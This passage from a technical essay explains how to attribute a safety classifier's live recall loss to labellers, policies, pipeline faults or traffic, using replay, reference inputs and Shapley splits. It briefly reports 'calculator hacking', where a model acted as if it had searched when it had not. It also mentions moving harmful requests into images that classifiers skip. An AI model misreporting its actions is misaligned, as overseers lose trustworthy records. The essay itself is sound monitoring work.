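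Leaving blocked conversations unlabelled distorts AUROC too. The four items in the earlier AUROC example (harmful ones at 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones at 0.5 and 0.1) gave 0.75. If the system blocks the item at 0.9 and nobody labels it, the remaining harmful item scores higher than one harmless item and lower than the other, so AUROC falls to 0.5, the same as chance. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found the same kind of bias when alerts from a medical model affect which outcomes hospitals observe. It proposes adding randomness to the alerts, so that the chance of observing each outcome is known and weighting can correct the estimate.

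Randomly letting flagged requests through would be unacceptable for the most dangerous content. A company could instead generate the blocked answer without delivering it, but wouldn't learn what the user would have asked next.

### Mistakes by the labeller

When harm is rare, a labeller's false positives do far more damage to the estimate than its false negatives. Dobi and colleagues give the formula. If θ is the true harmful share, r the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, the measured share is

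rθ + f(1 − θ).

In the sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, one is harmful. If the labeller finds it but also marks 0.1% of the harmless conversations as harmful, the team counts about 11 misses instead of one, and estimated recall falls from 90% to 45% (900/2,000). A new labeller that made half as many of these mistakes would raise the estimate to 60%, and the team might mistake that increase for an improvement in the classifier.

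The team could solve the formula for θ, but it would need to know f very precisely. An error of 0.01 percentage points in f, or one label in 10,000, changes the estimated number of misses by about 100. Having an expert check the 11 apparent misses is easier. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate jumps. It relabels the same sample and sends experts the violating items that most influence the estimate.

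Labellers can differ by much more than this. On one Pinterest policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points above that of a single human reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below. GPT-5.4's recall was 8 points below the reviewer's in a high-reasoning setting and 2 points above in a setup with the full policy document.

*MUSE* (2026) compared two generations of OpenAI models as judges of whether a target model had complied with a harmful request. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 labelled the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt and agreed on 83.7% of them. GPT-4o counted 23 turns (12.1%) as compliance, while GPT-5.2 counted only 9 of those 23 (4.7% of all turns) and no others. A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would have recorded about 60% fewer harmful answers. The sample is small and both models are now old, but the difference must come from the judges because the prompt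 and the labelled text were identical.

Updating an LLM judge can make its grades stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that graded essays. All five changed the severity of the grades, and the direction differed even between updates within one model family, so a fixed adjustment for "newer models" would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' errors also vary with the type of attack, the model that wrote the answer and the subject, so a fixed error rate for one judge would not work either. A shift in traffic can therefore change the judge's accuracy at the same time as the classifier's.

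The choice of labeller can reverse a conclusion. Sandoval and Topcu built an add-on that flips a classifier's verdicts when they are probably wrong. On one dataset, it raised the WildGuard classifier's agreement with a language-model labeller from 93.2% to 94.5%, but lowered the classifier's agreement with human labels from 98.7% to 95.7%. Neither comparison is neutral, because Sandoval and Topcu trained the add-on on the language model's labels and the dataset resembles WildGuard's training data.

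### New rules or a new way of applying them

A company may also decide that some content it used to allow is now harmful. Measured recall then falls because the classifier doesn't enforce the new rule. The company needs to retrain the classifier or move its threshold, which it wouldn't need to do if only the labeller had changed.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five language models each judge 200 records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, and all but one of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

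The researchers also rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions to a section at the front changed 2.7% to 9.1% of verdicts in the four smaller models, beyond the changes seen when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such excess. Rates in ordinary use may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Still, tidying up a policy document could change the measured accuracy of a classifier that never reads it.

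Both a more lenient policy and the switch of judges in *MUSE* moved nearly all verdicts one way, so the direction of the changes doesn't reveal the cause. A team can separate the causes with a third measurement, as the hospital study did, by having the new labeller apply the old policy to the same stored conversations. If measured recall is 90% with the old labeller and the old policy, 84% with the new labeller and the old policy, and 70% with both new, the new labeller accounts for 6 points of the drop and the new policy for 14. The split depends on whether the team changes the labeller or the policy first, since the same policy change affects different judges' verdicts by different amounts. The team also needs to relabel the offline test data before recalculating the performance gap, or it will be comparing an old standard with a new one.

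New guidelines for human reviewers can have the same effect as a new judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) distinguishes between whether a model fulfilled a harmful request and whether its answer could cause harm. Under the paper's guidelines, instructions for hacking are harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news is harmful only if someone might plausibly believe it. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding underwear. Two automated evaluators flagged the story as violent, and two others treated it as parody.

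The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the cutoff used to turn scores into labels. One judge rated 1,040 answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

A team can detect changes in a hosted judge by regularly using it to rescore a fixed set of examples with human labels. New traffic can't affect the gap between the judge's scores and those labels, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method on judges of answer quality. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The ten errors reflect the timing of two alarms, one for falling quality and one for changes on the fixed examples. If the judge's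 new scores set off the first alarm long before the second, the team will blame the product. For safety labels, the fixed set would need many difficult harmless examples, because false positives distort the estimate most.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and a new paper seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of the model 50 easy programming problems each from the website LeetCode and sent the answers unedited to the site's automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version.

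The June version had begun to surround its code with the formatting marks that chat programs use to display code in a separate box. The checker treated the marks as part of the program and rejected it. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the researchers hadn't tested whether the code itself was correct. The researchers' revised paper reports that with the extra text removed, March stayed at 52% and June rose to 70%, so the model's code had improved even though its original measured score fell by 42 points.

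Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed the arithmetic result. The original test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. When they added 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Both versions were guessing, and the March version scored higher on the original test because its usual guess was correct for primes. The revised paper used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

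The choice of non-primes probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes in their range, most of which are divisible by 2 or 3, so a model could easily get them right. The March version may have been able to spot small factors but not larger ones.

Whether the formatting marks caused a real failure depends on the software that receives the code. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a program that ran GPT-4's answers unedited would have broken in June. A safety classifier that writes its verdict as text can have the same fault. It is pipeline shift if the live parser can't read the verdict, and measurement change if only the evaluation script can't.

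Such faults still affect safety labels. In the study by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often returned verdicts in a broken format after a policy was reworded. When the unreadable replies were excluded, rewording changed 7.6% of its verdicts beyond normal variation. Counting each unreadable reply as a changed verdict raised the figure to 26.6%.

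## Replaying traffic to measure each cause

Replay means scoring the same conversation again through the other data pipeline, so any difference between the two scores beyond random noise must come from the pipeline. Ötles and colleagues used this method with hospital records, extracting the live year's records a second time through the data warehouse.

### Google's rule 37

Google had published similar advice several years earlier. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning* gives 43 rules for engineers who build machine-learning products. Rule 37, "Measure Training/Serving Skew", divides the drop in performance from training to live use into three steps. Holdout data are examples that developers set aside from training, and next-day data are examples collected after the training period.

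| Step | What Zinkevich expects |
|---|---|
| From training data to holdout data | Always some difference, and not always a bad sign |
| From holdout data to next-day data | Always some difference; a large drop may mean that some features are time-sensitive |
| From next-day data to live data | No difference; a discrepancy "probably indicates an engineering error" |

The difference between holdout and next-day data corresponds to the hospital study's time term, and the difference between next-day and live data corresponds to its infrastructure term. The hospital study supplied a formula and measured results for one model, while the rule gives neither.

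The guide's web page has no date. Zinkevich gave a talk, *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016), at a NeurIPS workshop, and a blog recommended *Rules of Machine Learning* (2017) on 17 January of that year. The page's appendix mentions events of 2019, so Google has edited the page since the blog post, and the original wording of rule 37 may have been different.

Zinkevich suspects the engineers because one example should get "exactly the same result" in training and in serving, but that standard is too strict for many language models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that hosted models usually return slightly different token probabilities for identical requests. A team that replays traffic therefore has to measure this variation before it can blame the pipeline for a difference.

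### What to store when the classifier decides

Replay requires records that the team saved when the classifier first processed the traffic. Rule 29 in Zinkevich's guide is to save the inputs a model used in serving, at least for a small fraction of examples if saving all of them is impossible. Records for a safety classifier need to include more than the text.

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
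| The conversation as the user and the guarded model wrote it, with files and retrieved documents | Sending it through the other path |
| The exact text or tokens that the classifier received | Checking whether the live path changed the conversation |
| The classifier's raw output, the parsed score, the threshold and the action | Telling a parser fault from a different judgement |
| Versions of the classifier, guarded model, template, tokenizer and parser | Rebuilding the path |
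| The time of the decision and the conversation's chance of selection for review | Leaving out later turns and weighting the sample |

The team needs to store retrieved documents in full. If it repeats a user's search a month later, the search index may have changed and return different documents, and the replay will then include a change that has nothing to do with the path. Zinkevich warns of a similar problem in rule 31, that a table can change between training and serving and so change a model's prediction for the same item.

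A live classifier may score an answer before the guarded model has finished it. If the offline path receives the complete answer, part of its advantage comes from text the live classifier didn't have, like the later edits to the hospital's records. The team can measure this part by replaying each conversation through the offline path twice, once with only the text that existed at the time of the decision and once with the complete text. Engineers can't eliminate the difference between those two replays without making users wait longer.

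### Running the replay

The team samples live conversations, giving each a known chance of selection, and has the sample labelled. It then scores the sample through the offline path with the same version of the classifier and compares each offline verdict with the live one. It measures the change in recall on the harmful conversations and the change in the false positive rate on the harmless ones. Both verdicts are checked against the same label, so a change of labeller can't create a difference between the paths.

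Before that comparison, the team should send the sample through a copy of the live path and check that it reproduces the stored scores. If it doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the copy differs from the live path. Sandoval and Topcu ran a similar check when they extracted Llama-Guard-3's activations a second time. The new activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99996 with the stored ones, an angle of about half a degree.

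Sending the sample through the same path twice shows how often verdicts change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its design, comparing two samples from one unchanged model. The method it adapts also used positive controls, which are changes of known effect that the test should detect. A classifier team could cut the last third off some conversations and check whether the replay shows a loss.

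If the live and offline paths disagree by more than chance, engineers can locate the fault by swapping one stage at a time, as the hospital researchers did with groups of features. A good first swap is to give the offline scoring code the exact text that the live classifier received. If the offline code then produces the live score, the cause is how the live path assembled the text, but if its score doesn't change, the cause is a later stage, such as the parser.

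### Missing data and retired models

A replay needs the original conversations, which may no longer exist. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, so the scores may remain after the text has been deleted. This rule covers flagged chats, so it doesn't guarantee that harmful conversations the systems missed will still be available.

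Privacy rules and technical limits also exclude some conversations, which can bias the result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They replayed some to forecast how new OpenAI models would behave, and used others to check the forecasts after release. They left out temporary chats, business customers, API traffic and users who hadn't allowed the company to use their data for improving models. They also left out conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't process the files. A safety-classifier team with the same limitation would lose many of the long inputs that truncation affects, so it would probably underestimate the pipeline's share of the gap.

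Removing personal information also makes the replayed text differ from the text the live classifier scored. The team can account for this by sending the redacted text through both paths, but a classifier that looks for leaked personal data would then have little left to detect.

Replay is harder when a model has been retired. Customers of a hosted classifier usually can't run last year's version, and a probe can't be rerun without activations from the guarded model it was trained on. A team that controls its own models can avoid this by archiving the weights and the serving software together.

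The most misleading obstacle to a replay is a log that stores incomplete text. If the log contains only shortened text, neither a replay nor a labeller can reveal the truncation. If it omits the system prompt or tool outputs, the replay shows a drop in performance caused by the log's omissions. Where privacy rules forbid a second full copy of the text, the team can store a hash, a short code computed from the text. They can later rebuild the classifier's input, compute its hash and check whether it matches the one recorded at the decision.

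### Two periods and two paths

Suppose a team has harmful conversations from launch and from the current month, all labelled by the same labeller under the same policy. The team runs each set through each path and measures recall. The figures below are invented.

| | Offline path | Live path |
|---|---|---|
| Old traffic | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| New traffic | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The gap is the difference between old traffic on the offline path and new traffic on the live path, or 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. The team can get from one to the other by changing the traffic first:

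traffic: 0.92 − 0.89 = 0.03; pipeline: 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09.

Or it can change the path first:

pipeline: 0.92 − 0.86 = 0.06; traffic: 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

Both calculations account for the whole gap, but the pipeline's share is three times as large as traffic's in one and equal to it in the other.

The two answers differ because the causes interact. Suppose the live path cuts off the end of long conversations, and long conversations have become more common since launch.

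| Harmful conversations | Share of old traffic | Share of new traffic | Recall, offline path | Recall, live path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| Long | 20% | 30% | 68% | 38% |

These figures produce all four recalls above. For example, recall for new traffic on the live path is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 38% = 80%. Truncation lowers recall on long conversations by 30 points, so it lowers overall recall by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points on launch traffic and 0.3 × 30 = 9 points on current traffic. The extra three points arise only because the live path truncates text and users now send more long conversations. We attribute them to the pipeline if we change the traffic first and to traffic if we change the path first.

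Banks have the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual practice of replacing one input at a time and recording how much the forecast moves. The movements always add up to the total, but the share of each input depends on the order. The solution they examine first is to average over every possible order, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. In the example, the averages are

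traffic: (0.03 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.045; pipeline: (0.09 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.075.

Fixing the truncation today would raise recall by 9 points, and fixing it at launch would have raised it by 6. The average, 7.5 points, is a fair way to divide the whole gap, but it doesn't predict the effect of a repair at either time. A team deciding whether to repair its pipeline should use the 9-point figure.

The hospital researchers had only three of the four cells, because their live feed wasn't running in the earlier year and they had no live scores for that year's patients. Their published split changes the time first, so the infrastructure term includes any interaction between the two causes.

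A classifier team can fill the fourth cell by sending old conversations through a copy of today's live path, with enforcement switched off so that replayed attacks don't get accounts suspended. Scores recorded at launch can't replace the replayed scores if the live path has changed since then. Comparing the two sets of scores for the same conversations shows how much the live path has changed.

The table is for a case where the original offline test used real traffic. If the team tested on a benchmark instead and got a recall of 0.95, the full gap is 0.15, and the first 0.03 (0.95 − 0.92) comes from test-set mismatch.

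The choice of dates also affects the traffic term. In the data Williams and colleagues examined, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour often varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation. Even so, a team that compares a single launch week with a single recent week could mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a trend.

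### What pairing adds

Suppose the new-traffic sample contains 400 harmful conversations, with these results.

| | Caught live | Missed live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught offline | 316 | 40 | 356 |
| Missed offline | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Recall is 356/400 = 0.89 offline and 320/400 = 0.80 live. If b conversations are caught only offline, c are caught only live and n is the total, then

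difference = (b − c)/n = (40 − 4)/400 = 0.09,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(44 − 3.24) / 400 = 0.016.

This is the formula in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by √n, for the case where each difference is 1, 0 or −1. Treating the two recalls as if they came from separate samples gives

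√(0.89 × 0.11/400 + 0.80 × 0.20/400) = 0.025.

The 95% interval for the pipeline loss is 0.06 to 0.12 with pairing and 0.04 to 0.14 without it. To match the paired precision with separate samples, the team would need about 1,000 harmful conversations for each path instead of the same 400 for both. The smaller sample matters because harmful conversations are rare and expensive to find.

Scoring the same sample with both paths makes the comparison more precise. Some conversations are harder to classify than others, and a sample may contain too many hard ones by chance. When both paths score that sample, the extra hard conversations affect both results about equally, so their effect mostly cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this improvement "free" because it requires no extra data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example of an unpaired comparison,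 in which two models that score about 50% on a 164-question test must differ by 11 points for the result to be statistically significant.

Shadow tests often don't compare versions on the same requests. *PEAR* (2026) describes tests of an industrial search system that send copies of live requests to independent groups, one for each version, without matching individual requests across groups. This is enough to compare averages, but a classifier team that sent each copied conversation to both paths would get a smaller error from the same number of conversations, and a list of those whose results changed.

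The standard error of 0.016 assumes that the 400 conversations are independent. If 100 of them came from one attacker using one template, they would probably pass or fail together, and the true uncertainty would be larger. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, which for a classifier could be users or attack templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with paraphrases of a question.

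Pairing helps only with the pipeline term, because old and new traffic consist of different conversations and can't be paired. With 400 harmful conversations from each period, the estimated recall loss from traffic on the offline path is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.021 and an interval of about −0.01 to 0.07. The team could therefore be confident that its pipeline was losing recall without knowing whether the change in traffic had any effect.

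The team would need even more data to show that one cause is larger than the other. The averaged shares of 0.075 and 0.045 differ by 0.03, but with 400 conversations from each period, the interval for that difference is about −0.02 to 0.08. The interval would exclude zero with roughly 930 conversations from each period.

Comparing how many harmful conversations the live and offline paths catch takes few labels. Conversations that get the same verdict on both paths don't affect the difference, so reviewers only need to label those whose verdicts differ. Suppose the verdicts differ on 2,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find that 100 of these are harmful and caught only offline, while 10 are harmful and caught only live. The live path then catches 90 fewer harmful conversations. Converting the 90 into a change in recall still requires estimating how many of the million conversations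 are harmful, including those that both paths miss.

*RADE* (2026) recommends using the disagreement rate to compare consecutive versions of a system, and points out that a high rate isn't necessarily bad, because an update may correct earlier mistakes. The rate misses any change that leaves the verdict the same. With a threshold of 0.6, a score that falls from 0.95 to 0.65 doesn't count as a disagreement, although a slightly larger fall would let the conversation through. Teams should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts.

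### When the guarded model has changed too

A classifier that reads a model's answers can lose accuracy when that model is updated and writes differently. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on answers that ten language models gave to jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling, while WildGuard's ranged from 80.0 to 94.5. F1 also depends on the share of answers that are harmful, which probably differed between the ten models, so the classifiers' ability to recognise harm may vary less than these scores do.

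To measure this effect separately, the team needs a third term and two new sets of conversations.

| Prompts | Answers | Source of the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old model | Log |
| Old | New model | Run the new model on old prompts |
| New | Old model | Run the old model on new prompts |
| New | New model | Log |

Scoring each set through both paths gives eight cells instead of four. The team also has to label the generated answers, because the new model may refuse a request that the old one fulfilled.

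Splitting the gap in one fixed order requires only one extra cell. Suppose recall is 0.90 when the offline path scores the new model's answers to old prompts. The change in answers then accounts for 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 of the gap, the change in prompts for 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01, and the pipeline for 0.09 as before. This order still works if the company has retired the old model, but averaging over all six orders doesn't, because three of them change the prompts before the answers and so require the old model to answer new prompts.

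Generating answers is harder than rescoring stored ones. The team can replay an old coding session through a classifier with the tool outputs in the log, but a new model may call different tools or edit different files, so the log may lack the outputs it needs. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Random guessing would give 50%.

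The same researchers split their forecasting errors much as the hospital study did. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it answer prompts from the deployment of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. After the release, they used the same test environment to have GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment. The difference between the two simulated rates measured the effect of the prompts, and the difference between the second simulated rate and the rate in real use measured the effect of the environment.

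In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the test environment caused most of the largest forecast errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. With a perfect test environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects that the main cause was a difference between its sampling and production pipelines, which it has since corrected. It expects environment errors to be easier to reduce than those caused by changing prompts.

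These errors describe a guarded model's behaviour, so they don't measure any classifier's performance gap. The design has only three cells, because nobody could observe GPT-5.4 in real use on the prompts that GPT-5.2 had received. The design also regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how users would have responded to the new model.

Dividing the pipeline into stages increases the number of runs needed. Mei and Lin note that averaging over all orders for k inputs requires up to 2ᵏ runs. Prompts, answers and four pipeline stages make six inputs, which require up to 64 runs. Mei and Lin also describe an average that needs fewer runs because it keeps related inputs together in the order. With prompts and answers in one group and the four stages in another, it needs 36. The resulting shares depend on the grouping, so the team should choose the groups before it sees the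 results.

Some combinations won't run. For instance, a new parser may be unable to read the old classifier's output. Mei and Lin advise treating such dependent parts as a single input.

### Reference inputs

Full replays take effort, so a team may run them only every few months. Between replays, it can send a fixed set of labelled examples, called reference inputs, through the live path at regular intervals. The examples never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the pipeline or from a new version of the classifier.

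This kind of monitoring can be very sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning by repeatedly sending fixed prompts to language models, requesting one token of output each time and comparing the average log probabilities. Their method cost about a thousandth as much as existing ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a similar approach, with an initial stage before the change and a later stage to detect it. It lists quantization and system prompt edits among the changes that can occur in a deployed model. Reference inputs still need labels, because both methods detect that a model has changed but don't measure whether a classifier has become less accurate.

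Labels make a shifted threshold easy to see. In the worst case Shire and Kim measured, an update raised a probe's false positive rate from about 1% to 15%. On a reference set with 500 harmless prompts, the probe would have gone from flagging about five of them to flagging about 75.

The examples have to enter the system where users' messages do. Examples sent straight to the classifier skip the software that assembles the conversation, where truncation and template faults occur. The set should include long files, retrieved documents, tool calls and conversations with many turns. The team also has to exempt the test account from suspension, because the account will regularly send harmful requests.

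Even a varied set of examples can miss rare faults. If the set is a random sample of 200 past conversations and a new fault affects 1% of conversations, the chance that it affects at least one example is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the fault affects one conversation in 1,000, the chance is only about 18%. Short faults can also occur between checks. The hospital's live feed failed on ten separate days of the year, and a weekly check could have missed most of them.

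If a fault has existed since the first day, the scores stay steady and there is no earlier, correct score to compare them with. The 256-character limit in the hospital's database query was one such fault. To find one, the team also has to score the reference inputs through the offline path and compare the two results, as in rule 37.

Reference inputs also can't detect traffic shift, since they stay the same while users change. Nor can they show how much a pipeline fault matters, because that depends on how many live conversations resemble the affected examples. In the truncation example, long reference conversations would have scored the same at launch and six months later, while the recall lost to the fault rose from 6 points to 9. *RADE* therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh set that reflects changed traffic.

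## What can be inferred when traffic cannot be replayed

When privacy rules or incomplete logs prevent a replay, a team may have only the text its classifier received, or only the scores. Those records can show that something changed, but often not whether the change came from the users or the pipeline.

### Identical inputs from different causes

Suppose 100 of a month's 10,000 conversations contain a long server log followed by a request for a script that guesses passwords. The next month, the classifier receives 100 logs and no such requests. These users may now only want help reading their logs, in which case nothing is wrong. Or a new length limit may be cutting off the classifier's copy after the log while the guarded model still receives the request, in which case the classifier misses 100 harmful conversations. The classifier receives the same text and returns the same scores either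 way, so no test on its inputs or scores can tell the two apart, however much data the team collects.

In symbols, let z be a conversation as the user wrote it and x the text that reaches the classifier. Then

P(x) = Σ P(z) P(x | z), summed over all z.

Traffic shift changes P(z) and pipeline shift changes P(x | z), but without replay the team observes only P(x). Replay also supplies z. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) makes the same distinction between "population shift", a change in the patients, and "acquisition shift", a change in the scanner or its settings. It argues that researchers can generally work out what caused what in a dataset only if they know how it was collected.

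*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed that guessing the cause of a change can be worse than ignoring the change. Its example is a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening falls if users listen less, but it also falls if a database join fails to match users to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. Users affected by the failed join are no more likely to leave than before.

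The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score without new labels. One standard method, importance weighting, assumes that the users changed and gives more weight to old users who resemble current ones. Another, optimal transport, assumes that only the recording changed, so it matches each current record to an old one and keeps the old label. The table gives the average error of each estimate, on F1's scale of 0 to 1.

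| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is true. When the assumption is false, or when both causes are present, it would have been more accurate to assume that performance hadn't changed.

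### Evidence from outside the inputs

A team that can't replay traffic therefore needs information that the inputs don't contain. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that drift tests reveal little about whether a parsing error or a seasonal change triggered them, and that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue.

The release history is the easiest place to look, but when releases are frequent, a change in scores soon after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. If a team releases software every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, every change in the scores falls within a day of a release. A change after two weeks without a release is more informative. It suggests that user traffic changed, provided that no outside supplier updated a hosted model in the meantime.

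The speed of the change also helps identify its cause, because software faults tend to start suddenly, while users' habits usually change over weeks. But the security scare of October 2026 could have changed harmless traffic within days, and a fault can grow slowly. Leest and colleagues give the example of a daily data snapshot that stops refreshing, so the model's information gets a day older every day.

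An effect confined to one server or software version is much stronger evidence of a pipeline change. For example, a team could install a new version on a random 10% of its servers and record how often the classifier flags a conversation.

| | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Last week, old version | 2.3% |
| This week, old version | 2.0% |
| This week, new version | 1.4% |

The total fall is 0.9 points. The change in traffic accounts for 0.3 points, which is the fall on the servers still running the old version. The new software accounts for the other 0.6, because both versions received the same week's traffic. This is the hospital study's three-dataset design, without replaying anything. With 450,000 conversations on the old version this week and 50,000 on the new one, the 95% interval for the software's share is about 0.5 to 0.7 points.

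The comparison depends on random assignment, but users choose when to update an app. Those who update early may ask different questions, so a difference between app versions could come from the users. Comparing the same two groups in the week before the release would help reveal this. The team also needs labels to find out whether the missing flags were correct.

Reference inputs are the most direct test, but they reveal only faults that affect at least one of them. A set without a long log followed by a request would not have revealed the fault in the example above.

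In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues propose an order for such an investigation. The team investigating the change draws a map of what feeds into what, including settings such as the model version and the age of the data. It first finds the subsystem where the change began, then looks for a faulty component there, and only then considers outside causes. If neither a recorded fault nor a known outside event explains the change, the team records the result as "cannot determine". The paper outlines the approach without testing it, but this option is useful because a team without it may attribute the change to users whenever it fails to find a bug.

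### Splitting a loss between inputs and labels

Machine-learning researchers usually classify losses of performance differently. Let X be the classifier's input and Y the correct label. Covariate shift is a change only in P(X), which is how common each input is. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which is how likely a given input is to be harmful. Analysts can detect pure concept shift only with labels, because it doesn't change the inputs or the classifier's scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that without labels, analysts can reliably predict a loss of performance only under specific assumptions, such as that no concept shift has occurred.

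With labels from both periods, analysts can use the method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) set out in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let P be the old data, Q the new data, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the model's average error on input x in each. The two errors can be compared only on inputs that occur in both datasets, so the researchers construct a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

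s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Writing E_S for an average over S, and likewise for P and Q, the change in error is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is large if familiar inputs on which the model always did badly have become more common. The second compares errors on the same inputs, so it measures the change in P(Y|X). The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. To estimate the terms, the analyst trains another classifier to predict which dataset each input came from, and gives the most weight to inputs that this classifier can't confidently assign to either dataset.

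Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 percentage points, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7, so most of the loss came from people with the same recorded traits having different chances of employment in the two states. The researchers knew why, because they had deliberately left out education, which people in Maryland tend to have more of. A model trained on West Virginia data that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

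The method needs overlapping inputs and a measure that averages over individual items, which excludes F1 and, by the same reasoning, AUROC. Recall is also unsuitable because it averages over harmful items only, and whether a fixed classifier catches a harmful item depends only on the input. The second term is therefore always zero, and the method would attribute any loss of recall to P(X). A team would have to use the overall error rate or the Brier score instead.

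Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss more finely. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and treat each variable's dependence on its causes as a separate mechanism that can change. Let Val(C) be the change in performance when only the mechanisms in set C take their new form. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism d is its Shapley value:

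share of d = (1/n) × Σ [Val(C with d added) − Val(C)] / (n−1 choose |C|),

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves d out, and |C| is the number of mechanisms in C. For two mechanisms, this is the average over both orders that divided the replay gap between traffic and pipeline. The researchers can't observe most of the combinations, so they estimate them by reweighting the data they have.

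Their main example is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the Midwest of the United States, after removing older patients to create an age difference between regions, and tested it on 250 patients in the South. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to patients' ages. This was reassuring because the method had detected the difference they created. When they put more older patients into the training data, the drop in performance between regions shrank by 36.6%.

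### Why the split does not isolate the pipeline

Both kinds of shift can come from users or from software.

| | Changes how common inputs are, P(X) | Changes how likely an input is to be harmful, P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Users paste in longer files | Users move harmful requests into images that the classifier doesn't read |
| Pipeline | A new setting adds retrieved documents to more requests | A length limit removes the request that follows a log |

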